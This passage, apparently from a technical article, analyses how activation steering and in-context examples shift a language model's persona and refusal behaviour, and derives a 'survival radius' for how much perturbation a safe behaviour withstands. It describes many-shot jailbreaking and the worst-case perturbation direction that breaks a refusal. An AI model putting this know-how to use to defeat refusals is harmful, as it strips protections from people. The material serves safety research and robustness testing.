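| 4 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Crossover point N* | 25 | 16 | 9 |

Because c is the unwanted persona, the safe log-odds are S = −log o. The safe behavior holds as long as the prompt contains fewer than N* examples. Steering away from the persona at m = −0.5 raises N* from 16 to 25, and steering at m = −1 raises it to 36. Each further step of the same size in m offsets more examples than the last, because each new example adds less evidence than the one before.

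### Testing the model

Bigelow and colleagues used five datasets of 1,000 questions each. Three cover the "dark triad" of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it. The persona would answer "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the rest, so a model cannot match it by always answering "Yes". The researchers read the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" directly instead of sampling replies. They chose these personas because models rarely adopt them by default but do so almost completely within 128 examples, which makes the whole transition visible.

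They made the steering vectors by averaging differences between contrasting prompts. In a pilot test on Llama-3.1-8B, steering worked best at layer 12 and had no clear effect at most other layers. In the main experiment they tried 33 steering magnitudes from −10 to 10, closely spaced between −1 and 1, and 25 numbers of examples from 0 to 128. For each combination they drew 100 random sequences of examples, each with a random final question, giving 82,500 measurements per dataset.

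The researchers fitted the model to only 29 of the magnitudes, because very large ones break the pattern. For each dataset, they estimated a, b, γ and α from 725 averages, one for each pairing of a magnitude with a number of examples. To test the predictions, they held out about three neighboring magnitudes at a time, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the held-out results. Across the five datasets, the average correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98.

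That figure is a little less impressive than it looks, because the model adopts these personas after relatively few examples, and many of the 725 averages therefore lie on a plateau near 1, where prediction is easy. The crossover point is harder to predict because it lies on the steep part of the curve, and the correlation there was 0.97. The fit also supports the claim that the effects of steering and examples add. If steering changed how much the model learned from each example, γ would vary with m, but a single value of γ per dataset was enough to predict behavior at magnitudes left out of the fit.

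Small steering magnitudes affected narcissism less than the other four traits, and the model also needed more examples before it adopted narcissism. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the signal for this concept is weaker, which would make both steering and examples less effective.

The results were similar in other models. The correlation for behavior was 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B, and for the crossover point it was 0.91 and 0.97. In Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation for behavior was 0.98, although this larger model began to match the personas after only a few examples. The formula also worked, with a correlation of 0.96, on a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science, where the probability sometimes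 rose more sharply or levelled off sooner.

But steering had no clear effect on some models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the model may represent the concept in a non-linear way, their method of making steering vectors may have failed, or the model may not represent the concept distinctly. A developer therefore has to check that steering works on their model before using the formula. None of the tasks involved refusing a harmful request, so applying the formula to refusal is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

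Another of their results fits the theory less well. If a concept has one fixed direction, a vector computed from prompts that contain examples should resemble one computed from prompts without them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between the two dropped abruptly once the prompt contained a single example. After the researchers scaled the vectors to equal length, those computed with examples also had a weaker effect. They call this counterintuitive and do not explain it.

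### Why sudden changes matter for safety

Filling a prompt with examples of unwanted conduct is an attack called many-shot jailbreaking, and the belief dynamics model predicts how many examples the attack needs. As examples accumulate, the log-odds change smoothly but the behavior changes abruptly. In the table's middle column, the first four examples raise the probability of the unwanted persona only to 0.02, and the next 12 raise it to 0.50. A developer who tested only short prompts would therefore rarely see the unwanted behavior.

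Steering can also reduce the safety margin in a way that is obvious only near the boundary, where the unwanted persona's probability is close to 0.5. Suppose a developer adds a vector to make the model friendlier, and as a side effect it shifts the log-odds by 2 toward the unwanted persona. With no examples in the prompt, this raises the persona's probability from about 0.0003 to 0.0025, a difference that a test of a few hundred replies could easily miss. With 16 examples, the same vector raises it from 0.50 to 0.88.

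Bigelow and colleagues suggest that predicting these transition points could become an essential tool for safe control of language models. This may be possible because log-odds shift before behavior does. Someone who can read the model's token probabilities can see the log-odds of an unwanted answer move from −8 to −6 long before that answer turns up in sampled replies. For the same reason, a researcher can estimate how much disturbance a safe behavior can tolerate.

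### Evidence from other groups

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the effect of m on the log-odds more directly. They steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B at the layers that Bigelow and colleagues had used, and compared the log-probabilities each model gave to opposite answers to the same question. Their tests covered psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench. The log-odds followed a nearly straight line for small magnitudes, then bent and levelled off as the magnitude grew.

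The curve that Xu and colleagues fitted to the whole range explained more than 95 percent of the variation in most settings. However, it has nine adjustable constants, so a close fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a simpler formula. They also found similar curves when they changed the model's weights instead of adding a vector, including with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. LoRA's change to an activation depends on the activation itself and therefore on the prompt. So a straight line in m does not by itself show that the shift is the same for every prompt, which the comparison with a prior requires.

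In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive a sigmoid response to steering without assuming anything about beliefs, priors or evidence. They study a simplified language model in which each concept is a separate set of words, and each prompt contains words from only one concept. A word is more probable after a prompt from its own concept than after a prompt from another. The model stores one vector for each prompt and turns it into word probabilities with a single linear step followed by normalization. They assume that training has matched these probabilities to the data perfectly.

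The effect of steering then follows in a few lines. The steering vector is again a difference between two averages, and because the step from vectors to word scores is linear, adding it adds the corresponding difference in average scores. Scores are log-probabilities up to a constant, so steering changes the probability of a word z to

p_m(z | prompt) ∝ p(z | prompt) · e^(m·M(z))

where M(z) is the word's average log-probability after prompts that express the concept, minus its average after prompts that do not. If a word is typically three times as probable after prompts that express the concept, steering at m = 1 triples its weight, and m = 2 multiplies it by nine. The factor is the same for every prompt, which is exactly how a change of prior would behave.

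For a whole concept, the result is slightly different:

steered log-odds = unsteered log-odds + ν(m)

Here ν(m) increases with m for the target concept and grows at most in proportion to m, which produces the sigmoid shape. But ν can differ between prompts, because steering favors some of a concept's words more than others and the prompt determines which of them were probable before steering. The shift is exactly a·m if all the concept's words share one value of M and all other words share another. The constant shift that Bigelow and colleagues assume is therefore a special case in this theory, and it becomes less accurate as M varies more among the concept's words.

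Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derive that, for small m, the model's average prediction error on ordinary text rises with the square of m, while the log-odds of the concept shift roughly in proportion to m. Doubling a small m therefore roughly doubles the shift in log-odds but quadruples the added error, which helps explain why a developer cannot keep increasing the steering strength.

They tested the theory on 11 models, from a one-layer network to Qwen3-8B, with 12 concepts including "evil", "joy" and "lying". At each steering magnitude, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were sigmoid. Results were erratic for steering at early layers and for some harder concepts, such as lying. Some irregularities came from the judge, which had counted words like "cold" and "sad" as signs of evil. Giving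 it stricter instructions largely removed a false early peak.

### What the Bayesian reading adds

The sigmoid alone is poor evidence that steering changes a prior, because a theory with no Bayesian premises also produces one. Almost any system that adds up scores and converts them to probabilities will do the same. How steering combines with examples is more distinctive evidence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory has no term for evidence that accumulates in a prompt, so it cannot predict the crossover point.

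The simplified model also cannot explain the persona experiments. In that model, a steering vector acts directly on words, so at a given magnitude it would favor "Yes" on every question or "No" on every question. The persona would then become more likely on half of the questions and less likely on the other half, so its average probability would respond in much the same way to positive and negative steering. In the experiments, positive steering raised the average and negative steering lowered it. The vector must therefore change something that later layers combine with the content of the question. It is reasonable to call this a latent concept, but the result is not an argument for Bayes' rule in particular.

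Mathematically, the belief dynamics model is just a logistic regression with two inputs, m and N^(1−α). The Bayesian reading explains why the inputs should add on the log-odds scale and identifies which terms correspond to the prior. Prior sensitivity analysis requires this additivity, but it does not require the language model to carry out Bayesian inference internally. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses the same additive formula to study how steering and prompting shape what a model learns in training, and treats the formula as an approximation that holds only for interventions in a local range.

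Additivity may also depend on when the vector is present. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models read records of coin tosses and predict the next toss. They made a steering vector from the difference between records with 75 percent heads and records with 25 percent. They added it only at the last few tokens of a record, then showed the model 16 more tosses without steering. After the new tosses, at most 12 percent of the vector's effect remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24 percent in Qwen3-8B. When real tosses had produced the difference in predictions, 42 and 43 percent remained, respectively. A neutral passage of the same length did not remove the vector's effect, so the loss came from the new evidence.

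An ideal observer's prior would also lose influence over the prediction as tosses accumulated, because a coin's bias can take many values. But the steered predictions faded much faster than equivalent predictions based on real evidence. In the newer Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, 40 percent of the vector's effect survived, compared with 29 percent for real tosses. Li and colleagues note that Bigelow and colleagues kept their vector in place while the model read the evidence, and that a vector used this way acts as an offset that evidence does not remove. Standard refusal steering is also this kind of offset, because it adds the vector at every token position, but a vector that a developer adds briefly and then removes may not be.

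In the coin experiments, the weight models gave to evidence also depended on how it was presented. Across nine models, a written-out record of 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, while a summary giving only the number of heads and tails carried as much as 9 to 151. An ideal observer would treat the record and the summary identically. The fitted values of γ and α are therefore specific to how the examples were presented, and a crossover point measured with question-and-answer pairs may not apply to a prompt that summarizes the same information.

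## How large a perturbation does the safe behavior survive?

The survival radius, r*, is the largest perturbation budget under which the safe behavior still holds. If steering shifts the log-odds linearly, r* equals the safe log-odds, S, divided by the sensitivity of S to changes in the activation. S is the distance to the tipping point on the log-odds scale, and the sensitivity is how much one unit of perturbation can reduce S.

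The derivation takes one assumption from the belief dynamics model, that S is a linear function of the activation at the steered layer. The formulas below follow from that assumption and are not findings about any particular model.

### From a perturbation to a class of priors

Suppose that

S(h) = w·h + s₀

where h is the activation, after any steering, and s₀ is a constant. The vector w is the gradient of S. Each of its entries is the amount by which S rises when the matching entry of h rises by one.

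Now something adds a further vector δ to the activation, and the safe log-odds become S + w·δ. The product w·δ equals ‖w‖·‖δ‖·cos θ, where the double bars denote a vector's length and θ is the angle between the two vectors. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so a perturbation no longer than r changes S by at most r‖w‖. The most damaging choice points directly against w:

δ = −r·w/‖w‖

It lowers S by exactly r‖w‖.

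Like steering, the perturbation acts as a change of prior, here by a factor between e^(−r‖w‖) and e^(r‖w‖) in the odds of the safe concept. Shorter vectors along the same line produce every factor in between. The priors that a perturbation can reach are therefore exactly the density-ratio class around the steered prior, with

k = e^(r‖w‖)

We can convert between a length in activation space and a distance between priors using only ‖w‖. This fixed conversion doesn't work for ε-contamination, because the same perturbation budget would correspond to a different ε for each starting prior.

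### The survival radius

The safe conclusion flips when k equals the posterior odds, which are e^S. Setting e^(r‖w‖) equal to e^S gives

r* = S/‖w‖

This is the distance from the activation to the flat boundary where S is zero. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the same formula for the smallest change to an image that makes a linear classifier mislabel it. In the Bayesian version, the nearest point on the boundary also corresponds to the prior that a reverse-Bayes analysis would find.

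In the earlier two-entry example, w was (0.4, 0.2), with length 0.447. The average harmful instruction had log-odds of refusal of 0.4, and steering at m = 0.5 raised them to 0.9. The survival radius therefore rises from 0.89 to 2.01. The shortest vector that brings the steered activation to the boundary is (−1.8, −0.9).

The radius grew by 1.12, exactly the length of the vector that steering added, because v = (2, 1) points in the same direction as w. In general, steering changes the radius by m‖v‖·cos θ, where θ is now the angle between v and w. Steering can never extend the survival radius by more than the length of the vector it adds, and it extends the radius by much less when v is poorly aligned with w.

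At r*, the safe probability has fallen to 0.5, which few developers would accept. If they require a safe probability of at least τ, the radius becomes

r*(τ) = [S − log(τ/(1 − τ))] / ‖w‖

The subtracted term is 2.20 for τ = 0.9 and 4.60 for τ = 0.99. In the two-entry example, S is only 0.9 after steering, so requiring τ = 0.9 gives a radius of −2.90. A negative radius means that the model fails the requirement even without a perturbation. Here, well-aligned steering would have to move the activation another 2.90 units to meet it.

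Some perturbations are better measured by their largest entry than by their length. An engineer worried about rounding, for example, may know only a limit on the error in each entry of the activation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show how to adapt their method to other measures of size. For a limit on each entry, the sum of the absolute values of w's entries replaces ‖w‖. That sum is 0.6 in the example, so the steered refusal survives errors of up to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 in every entry. The two measures differ widely in large models, where an error of 0.1 in each of 4,096 entries produces a perturbation of length 6.4.

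### Several unsafe concepts

A model can fail in more than one way. It might adopt a malicious persona, for example, or treat the request as harmless fiction. For each unsafe concept j, let o_j be its posterior odds against the safe concept, and let w_j be the gradient of log o_j with respect to the activation. The safe probability is

1 / (1 + Σ o_j)

A perturbation δ multiplies each o_j by e^(w_j·δ), which is at most e^(r‖w_j‖). The safe probability therefore cannot fall below

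1 / (1 + Σ o_j·e^(r‖w_j‖))

The general bound that Wang and colleagues state for density-ratio classes gives the same expression if the safe concept keeps its original weight and each unsafe concept has its own upper limit.

Suppose o₁ = 0.1 with ‖w₁‖ = 1, and o₂ = 0.02 with ‖w₂‖ = 2. The second concept is one-fifth as probable but twice as sensitive.

| Budget r | Odds of concept 1, at most | Odds of concept 2, at most | Safe probability, at least |
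|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.09 | 0.35 |

The bound is cautious because it assumes the perturbation has its largest possible effect on both concepts at once, which is possible for a single vector only if w₁ and w₂ point the same way. If we aim the whole perturbation at one concept, the second becomes as probable as the safe one at r = ln(50)/2 = 1.96, and the first at r = ln(10) = 2.30. The true radius for a safe probability of 0.5 is therefore between 1.61 and 1.96.

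For several classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculate the distance to each boundary and take the smallest, which here is 1.96. This is right if the safe concept only has to remain the most probable one. A developer who wants it to be more probable than all the unsafe concepts combined needs to use the sum of their probabilities. In both cases the rarer unsafe concept is the nearer threat, and a developer who tracked only the most common failure would miss it.

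### From measurements to a radius

On a real model, w is unknown and S has to come from behavior. The calculation then has five steps.

1. Define the behavior and the perturbation. The researcher chooses the requests, the layer, the required probability τ and a rule for what counts as a safe reply. They also decide whether a perturbation must be the same at every token position, as standard steering is. If so, w is the sum of the gradients at all positions. If the perturbation can differ between positions, with a budget of r at each, the lengths of those gradients add instead. That can only shrink the radius.

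2. Measure S over a grid of steering magnitudes and contexts. The contexts should include hostile ones, partly because S is hard to estimate far from the tipping point. With 100 sampled replies and a safe probability of 0.996, the most likely result is no unsafe reply at all, which sets no upper limit on S. At a safe probability of 0.91, the same number of replies gives S to within about 0.7 either way. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, also ran ten random vectors at the same strengths, which is a useful control for the effect of disturbing the model at all.

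3. Fit a curve, using only magnitudes at which the model still works normally. The slope with respect to m gives the sensitivity along the steering vector.

4. Invert the fit. The researcher calculates S for the context of interest and divides by the sensitivity. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report each distance as a fraction of the length of the input. Dividing by the typical length of an activation would likewise make radii easier to compare between layers and models.

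5. Attach a confidence interval. One way is to resample the prompts many times, refit the curve each time and record the spread of the radii. The researcher should resample whole prompts, because the same prompt appears at every magnitude and its results are not independent.

The second step is easy for yes-or-no questions, where S is the difference between two log-probabilities, but harder for open-ended refusals. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tracks the margin between the model's scores for refusing and complying as it writes a reply. Averaged over the first five tokens, this margin ranked a successful jailbreak above a failed one about 77 percent of the time. That is much better than chance but not good enough to replace judging full replies, so a researcher would need to calibrate the margin against judgments of full replies.

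The probability of a single refusal word would be a worse choice. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyze, most words, even ones in the target concept, become more likely and then less likely as steering gets stronger. A drop in the probability of "sorry" could mean that the refusal has weakened, or only that the model has switched to a different refusal word.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) provides a precedent for the third step. It fits a straight line to the average difference between two answers' scores at seven magnitudes from −1.5 to 1.5. It also counts the prompts on which steering pushed the score the wrong way, which an average slope hides. The belief dynamics model needs more data than a straight line because it has four parameters. When Bigelow and colleagues fitted it, they gave less weight to the many measurements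 on the plateau near a probability of 1, which provide little information about the slope.

The usable range of magnitudes can be narrow. Bigelow and colleagues found a sigmoid response in Llama-3.1-8B between −3 and 3 for the dark-triad personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. At much larger magnitudes, the answers drifted toward an even split between "Yes" and "No", however many examples the prompt contained. Similarly, in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), refusal of unsafe requests in two small Qwen3 models peaked at a steering coefficient of 0.3 to 0.5, then fell to nearly zero at higher coefficients. A line fitted through both sides of that peak could have almost any slope. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) handles this by using the data to set a ceiling and treating readings above it as unreliable.

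A radius beyond this range is an extrapolation. If the fit is good only up to three steering units and the formula gives r* = 5, the data support a radius larger than the tested range, but not the specific value of 5.

### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a researcher has fitted the belief dynamics model to an unsafe persona and obtained a = 1.5, b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5. The safe log-odds are then

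S = 4 − 1.5m − 0.8√N

where N is the number of hostile examples in the prompt. Because the vector v points toward the unsafe persona, safety steering uses negative values of m.

Without steering, 16 hostile examples reduce S to 4 − 3.2 = 0.8, which gives a safe probability of 0.69. The behavior flips at N = 25, where 0.8√N reaches 4. With the same 16 examples, steering at m = −1 raises S to 2.3 and the safe probability to 0.91. The behavior then flips at N ≈ 47, where 0.8√N reaches 5.5.

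Suppose an unrelated intervention perturbs the steered model by up to one steering unit (a vector as long as v), and assume for now that v lies exactly along the most sensitive direction. The perturbation can then move S by at most 1.5 either way, which multiplies or divides the odds by at most k = e^1.5 = 4.5. With 16 hostile examples, S is then between 0.8 and 3.8, and the safe probability is between 0.69 and 0.98.

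The survival radius is 2.3/1.5 = 1.53 steering units, compared with 0.53 without steering. The steered radius is 0.61 for τ = 0.8 and 0.07 for τ = 0.9, so a developer who needs a safe probability of 0.9 has almost no margin, even though the undisturbed model meets the requirement.

The radius also depends heavily on the prompt. The table shows the steered model, still at m = −1.

| Hostile examples | S | Safe probability | Survival radius (steering units) | Lowest safe probability at a budget of one unit |
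|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 0.996 | 3.67 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.98 | 2.60 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 2.3 | 0.91 | 1.53 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

A developer who tested only prompts without hostile examples would report a radius more than twice as large as the one that applies after 16 hostile examples. At 25 examples, the worst one-unit perturbation exactly cancels the steering, so the model flips at the same point as the unsteered model. The developer should therefore report the radius with its context, or report the smallest radius among the contexts the model has to handle.

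Sampling error widens the range further. Suppose the standard errors are 0.3 for S and 0.2 for the slope, and the two errors are independent. The relative error of the ratio is then about 19 percent, which gives a 95 percent interval from 0.97 to 2.09 steering units. The developer could not quite claim that the behavior survives a budget of one unit. If the interval for the slope included zero, the data would set no upper limit on the radius, because dividing by a slope near zero can give an arbitrarily large radius.

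The researcher multiplies a radius in steering units by ‖v‖ to convert it into a length. If v has a length of 5 and a typical activation at that layer has a length of 20, a radius of 1.53 units is a length of about 7.7, or 38 percent of the length of a typical activation.

### Why one steering vector gives only an upper limit

The example assumed that v lies along the most sensitive direction. A fit to steering data cannot confirm this, because it measures the slope along v and nowhere else. That slope is

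|a| = ‖w‖·‖v‖·|cos θ|

Since the cosine is at most 1 in size, ‖w‖ is at least |a|/‖v‖, and so

r* ≤ S·‖v‖/|a|

The fitted slope therefore gives an upper limit on the survival radius. This limit can show that a behavior is fragile, but a safety claim needs a lower limit to show that the behavior is robust.

The true radius may be much smaller, and the steering data would look the same if it were. If the cosine of the angle between v and w is 0.3 in the illustrative example, the worst vector of length one steering unit moves S by 1.5/0.3 = 5 instead of 1.5. The survival radius then falls from 1.53 units to 0.46, and the range of safe probabilities at a budget of one unit widens from 0.69–0.98 to 0.06–0.999.

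Real steering vectors differ in their slopes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* plots refusal against steering strength for each of its directions. Refusal rose steeply along directions based on safety and content-policy refusals, and more gradually along those based on requests that the model lacked the ability or information to fulfil. Researchers who chose different vectors could therefore obtain quite different limits for the same model.

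Measuring more directions tightens the limit. If S changes by 3 per unit of length along one direction and by 4 along a perpendicular one, then ‖w‖ is at least √(3² + 4²) = 5. But a researcher cannot measure all 4,096 directions this way.

Someone with access to the model's weights can instead calculate the gradient of S, using the same procedure as in training. This gives w at the current activation, including its components in directions nobody thought to test. If S were exactly linear, this would be enough to determine how large a perturbation the safe behavior survives.

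Some evidence suggests that a gradient taken at a single point may be too small. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) examined how later layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct stretch or compress the space around an activation. Along the refusal direction, they found two basins, regions where the layers compress nearby activations together. One contained the activations of refusals and the other those of compliant replies. When they moved only the first token of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer. They did not measure S. But if small disturbances within a basin mostly shrink away, S will probably look less sensitive there than it is near the edge, and S/‖w‖ will overstate the radius.

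Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues handle curved boundaries by taking the step calculated from a linear model, recalculating the gradient at the new point and repeating until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, their perturbations averaged 0.2 percent of the image's length, compared with 4.7 percent for a method that uses a single gradient. Part of that gap arises because the single-gradient method changes every pixel by the same amount, which is inefficient when the goal is a short vector. The repeated method may also miss the shortest perturbation, so its result is still an upper limit on that perturbation's length, though usually a tighter one.

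### Random and worst-case directions

The squares of a random vector's components along 4,096 perpendicular axes add up to its squared length, so each square averages 1/4,096 of that total. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions therefore typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any one direction, so it typically moves S about 64 times less than the worst vector of the same length.

In the illustrative example, random noise of one steering unit typically moves S by 1.5/64 = 0.02, which changes the safe probability from 0.909 to 0.907 or 0.911. If the worst direction were more sensitive than v, with a slope of 5, the noise would typically move S by 0.08, and the probability could fall to 0.902. A test on a few hundred prompts could not distinguish these cases, even though the survival radius is 1.53 in the first and 0.46 in the second.

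*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers in d dimensions withstand random perturbations about √d times as large as worst-case ones. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) reports results for a small language-following network whose internal state has 64 numbers, so the expected ratio is around 8. At a radius of 0.5, the worst perturbation shifted the output by 0.840, and 256 random ones shifted it by 0.095 on average, a ratio of about 9.

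For S, about 5 percent of random vectors flip the behavior if they are 39 times as long as r*, and 16 percent do if they are 64 times as long. No more than half can flip it at any length, because the other half push S upward. In the illustrative example, 64 times r* is 98 steering units, far outside any range in which a linear fit has held. If noise of a moderate length often breaks a refusal, the likely explanation is that the noise has disrupted the model in some other way, or that the true survival radius is much smaller than the estimate.

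Many real disturbances fall between random noise and a deliberate attack. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) consider an adversary who can choose any vector within a random n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. The shortest damaging vector is then about √(d/n) times as long as r*. If a developer tunes the strengths of 16 steering vectors together in 4,096 dimensions, and their directions are unrelated to refusal, the most damaging combination must be about 16 times as long as r*, compared with 64 times for random noise. With 41 vectors, 1 percent of the dimensions, the factor is 10. In practice it may be lower, because vectors for unrelated traits often overlap with the refusal direction.

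Fawzi and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary is nearly flat. For one random direction in 4,096 dimensions, their proof requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be more than 20,000 times r*. That condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and their estimates were accurate for the image classifiers they tested. It is an open question whether the boundary between refusing and complying is flat enough.

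### The nearest published calculations

No published study appears to have applied all five steps to a steered safety behavior, but the crossover formula of Bigelow and colleagues comes close on the theoretical side. Solving their model for the steering magnitude instead of the number of examples would give the upper limit on r*.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) derives a guaranteed radius for a safety classifier, measured as the number of words or word pieces that an attacker can change in the prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a radius for reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. The derivation assumes that only the reward model's final linear step changes. To test the radius under other disturbances, the study sorts replies into ten groups by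 radius, adds noise to the whole network or to its inputs, and measures how often each group's results keep their sign. The same test would suit steered refusals. If r* is meaningful, refusals should survive more often on prompts with larger radii.

The closest experiment is in *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took candidate steering directions from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of simpler components. For each direction, they tried nine coefficients from 0 to 20 on 100 safety-related prompts and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 directions reached this threshold, mostly at coefficients of 2, 3 or 5. At a deep layer of the larger Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 did not reach it at any coefficient tested.

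Khan and colleagues recorded those directions as needing a coefficient larger than any they tested. A survival study should treat a behavior that never breaks the same way, because leaving such cases out would make the model look more fragile than it is. The measured thresholds also depend heavily on the rule for recognizing a refusal. Khan and colleagues used a keyword search that caught only 57.5 percent of refusals, so they expect their thresholds to be too high.

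They steered only toward refusal and left steering away from it for later work, so their thresholds measure how easily a model becomes more cautious. If S were exactly linear, each slope would apply in both directions, and the thresholds would give some information about fragility. But the log-odds shift needed to raise refusal by 10 percentage points depends on the starting rate. It is 0.41 from 50 to 60 percent and 0.81 from 80 to 90 percent. Converting their coefficients into survival radii would therefore require the refusal rate before steering and a measurement of S on the prompts the developer wants to protect.

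## When does the calculation mislead?

If a survival radius is too small, a developer adds safeguards that the model does not need, and if it is too large, the developer trusts a refusal that will break. Most known failures of the underlying assumptions can make the radius too large. Averaging over prompts can even produce a radius larger than that of any single prompt.

### The response is linear only within limits

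The formula r* = S/‖w‖ assumes that every unit of perturbation shifts S by the same amount. In the steering experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, this held only over a limited range of magnitudes. They suggest the model may represent belief linearly only in part of its activation space, and they leave open whether it represents belief in some other way elsewhere.

The limits apply to where the activation ends up, so steering leaves less room for a perturbation in the same direction. If a model is steered at m = −1 and the concept has a range of ±1.5, the fit holds for perturbations of up to 2.5 units toward the unsafe persona but only 0.5 units away from it. In the experiments, large enough magnitudes brought the answers back to chance, whereas under the formula a push away from the unsafe persona always makes the model safer. The formula can therefore give too large a radius for a heavily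 steered model.

A model that has fallen to chance on a yes-or-no question may well answer a harmful request with nonsense instead of complying. If the developer counts only harmful compliance as a failure, the true radius could be larger than the formula implies.

Part of the breakdown probably comes from normalization. Before a layer computes its update, it rescales the activation to a standard size. If the steering vector is much longer than the original activation, rescaling leaves almost nothing of the original. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that in the limit of very large magnitudes, the model's output no longer depends on the prompt. In the earlier two-entry example, the average harmful and harmless activations, (3, 1) and (1, 0), point 18 degrees apart. Steering along v = (2, 1) at m = 10 turns them into (23, 11) and (21, 10), which point only 0.1 degrees apart. Later layers can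 then hardly distinguish the two requests, so steering cannot have added the same amount to S for both.

Some responses to steering are not even approximately linear. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model toward five traits and found three kinds of response curve. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily and then collapsed. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's usual behavior of asking the user without replacing it. For eagerness to use tools, moderate steering made performance worse, while stronger steering produced a new, stable kind of behavior.

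A curve of the last kind can mislead anyone measuring a survival radius. A budget of r allows every vector up to length r, so the first failure sets the radius, even if the behavior returns at larger magnitudes. A researcher who tests only a few widely spaced magnitudes could miss that failure and report too large a radius.

The same study concludes that both the size and the direction of a vector affect coherence. Its main example is weak evidence that direction matters. The deference vector caused a collapse at a multiplier where the autonomy vector did not, but the deference vector was also 2.7 times as long, so its size could explain the difference.

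The calculation can also mislead if the researcher differentiates the wrong quantity. Average prediction error on ordinary text rises with the square of m, so its slope at m = 0 is zero however fragile the model is. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* concludes that any measure that treats positive and negative steering alike is likely to have this problem, and uses signed measures instead. S avoids the problem because it is signed.

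### Concepts overlap

Bigelow and colleagues assume that different concepts lie along nearly perpendicular directions. The survival radius does not depend on this assumption, because w already includes every direction that affects S, but the assumption matters when judging how much harm an ordinary disturbance will do. A random vector typically has to be far longer than r* to do as much damage as the worst-case vector of length r*, whereas a vector for a concept that overlaps with refusal may need to be only a few times r*.

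The overlap can be substantial. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati et al., 2026), Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rated them for six emotions after each sentence. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. These side effects were partly predictable from a map of the emotions based on the model's ratings. The distance between two emotions on the map correlated with the effect of steering one on the other (r = 0.65). For story genres, the correlation was 0.42. The study did not include refusal, but a similar map that did might show a developer which personality vectors to test first.

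Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that overlap between concept directions is unavoidable once a model represents more than d concepts in a space with d dimensions, because such a space has room for at most d perpendicular directions. They keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction and work out how overlap affects steering.

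For each prompt, they consider the line from its activation to one that would produce a fluent reply expressing the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many prompts rarely points exactly along this line, and its sideways component mixes the target concept with others. The target concept appears sooner if it dominates this mixture, and later or not at all if the others do. The name "cylindrical" comes from this geometry, in which the line is an axis and the outcome depends on the angle around it.

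A researcher can estimate the size of the sideways component but cannot tell from the axis and the steering vector alone which angles are favorable, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector. For example, if three concepts have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the vector (1, 1) could be the third concept alone or equal amounts of the first two.

Gao and colleagues tested whether prompts with similar axes respond similarly to steering. For each prompt, they recorded the steering strength at which a concept first appeared in the output. In Gemma-2B, prompts with similar axes did not tend to need similar strengths (r = −0.034). When they removed the sideways component from the steering vector, the output stayed coherent at larger strengths, but the concept took longer to appear.

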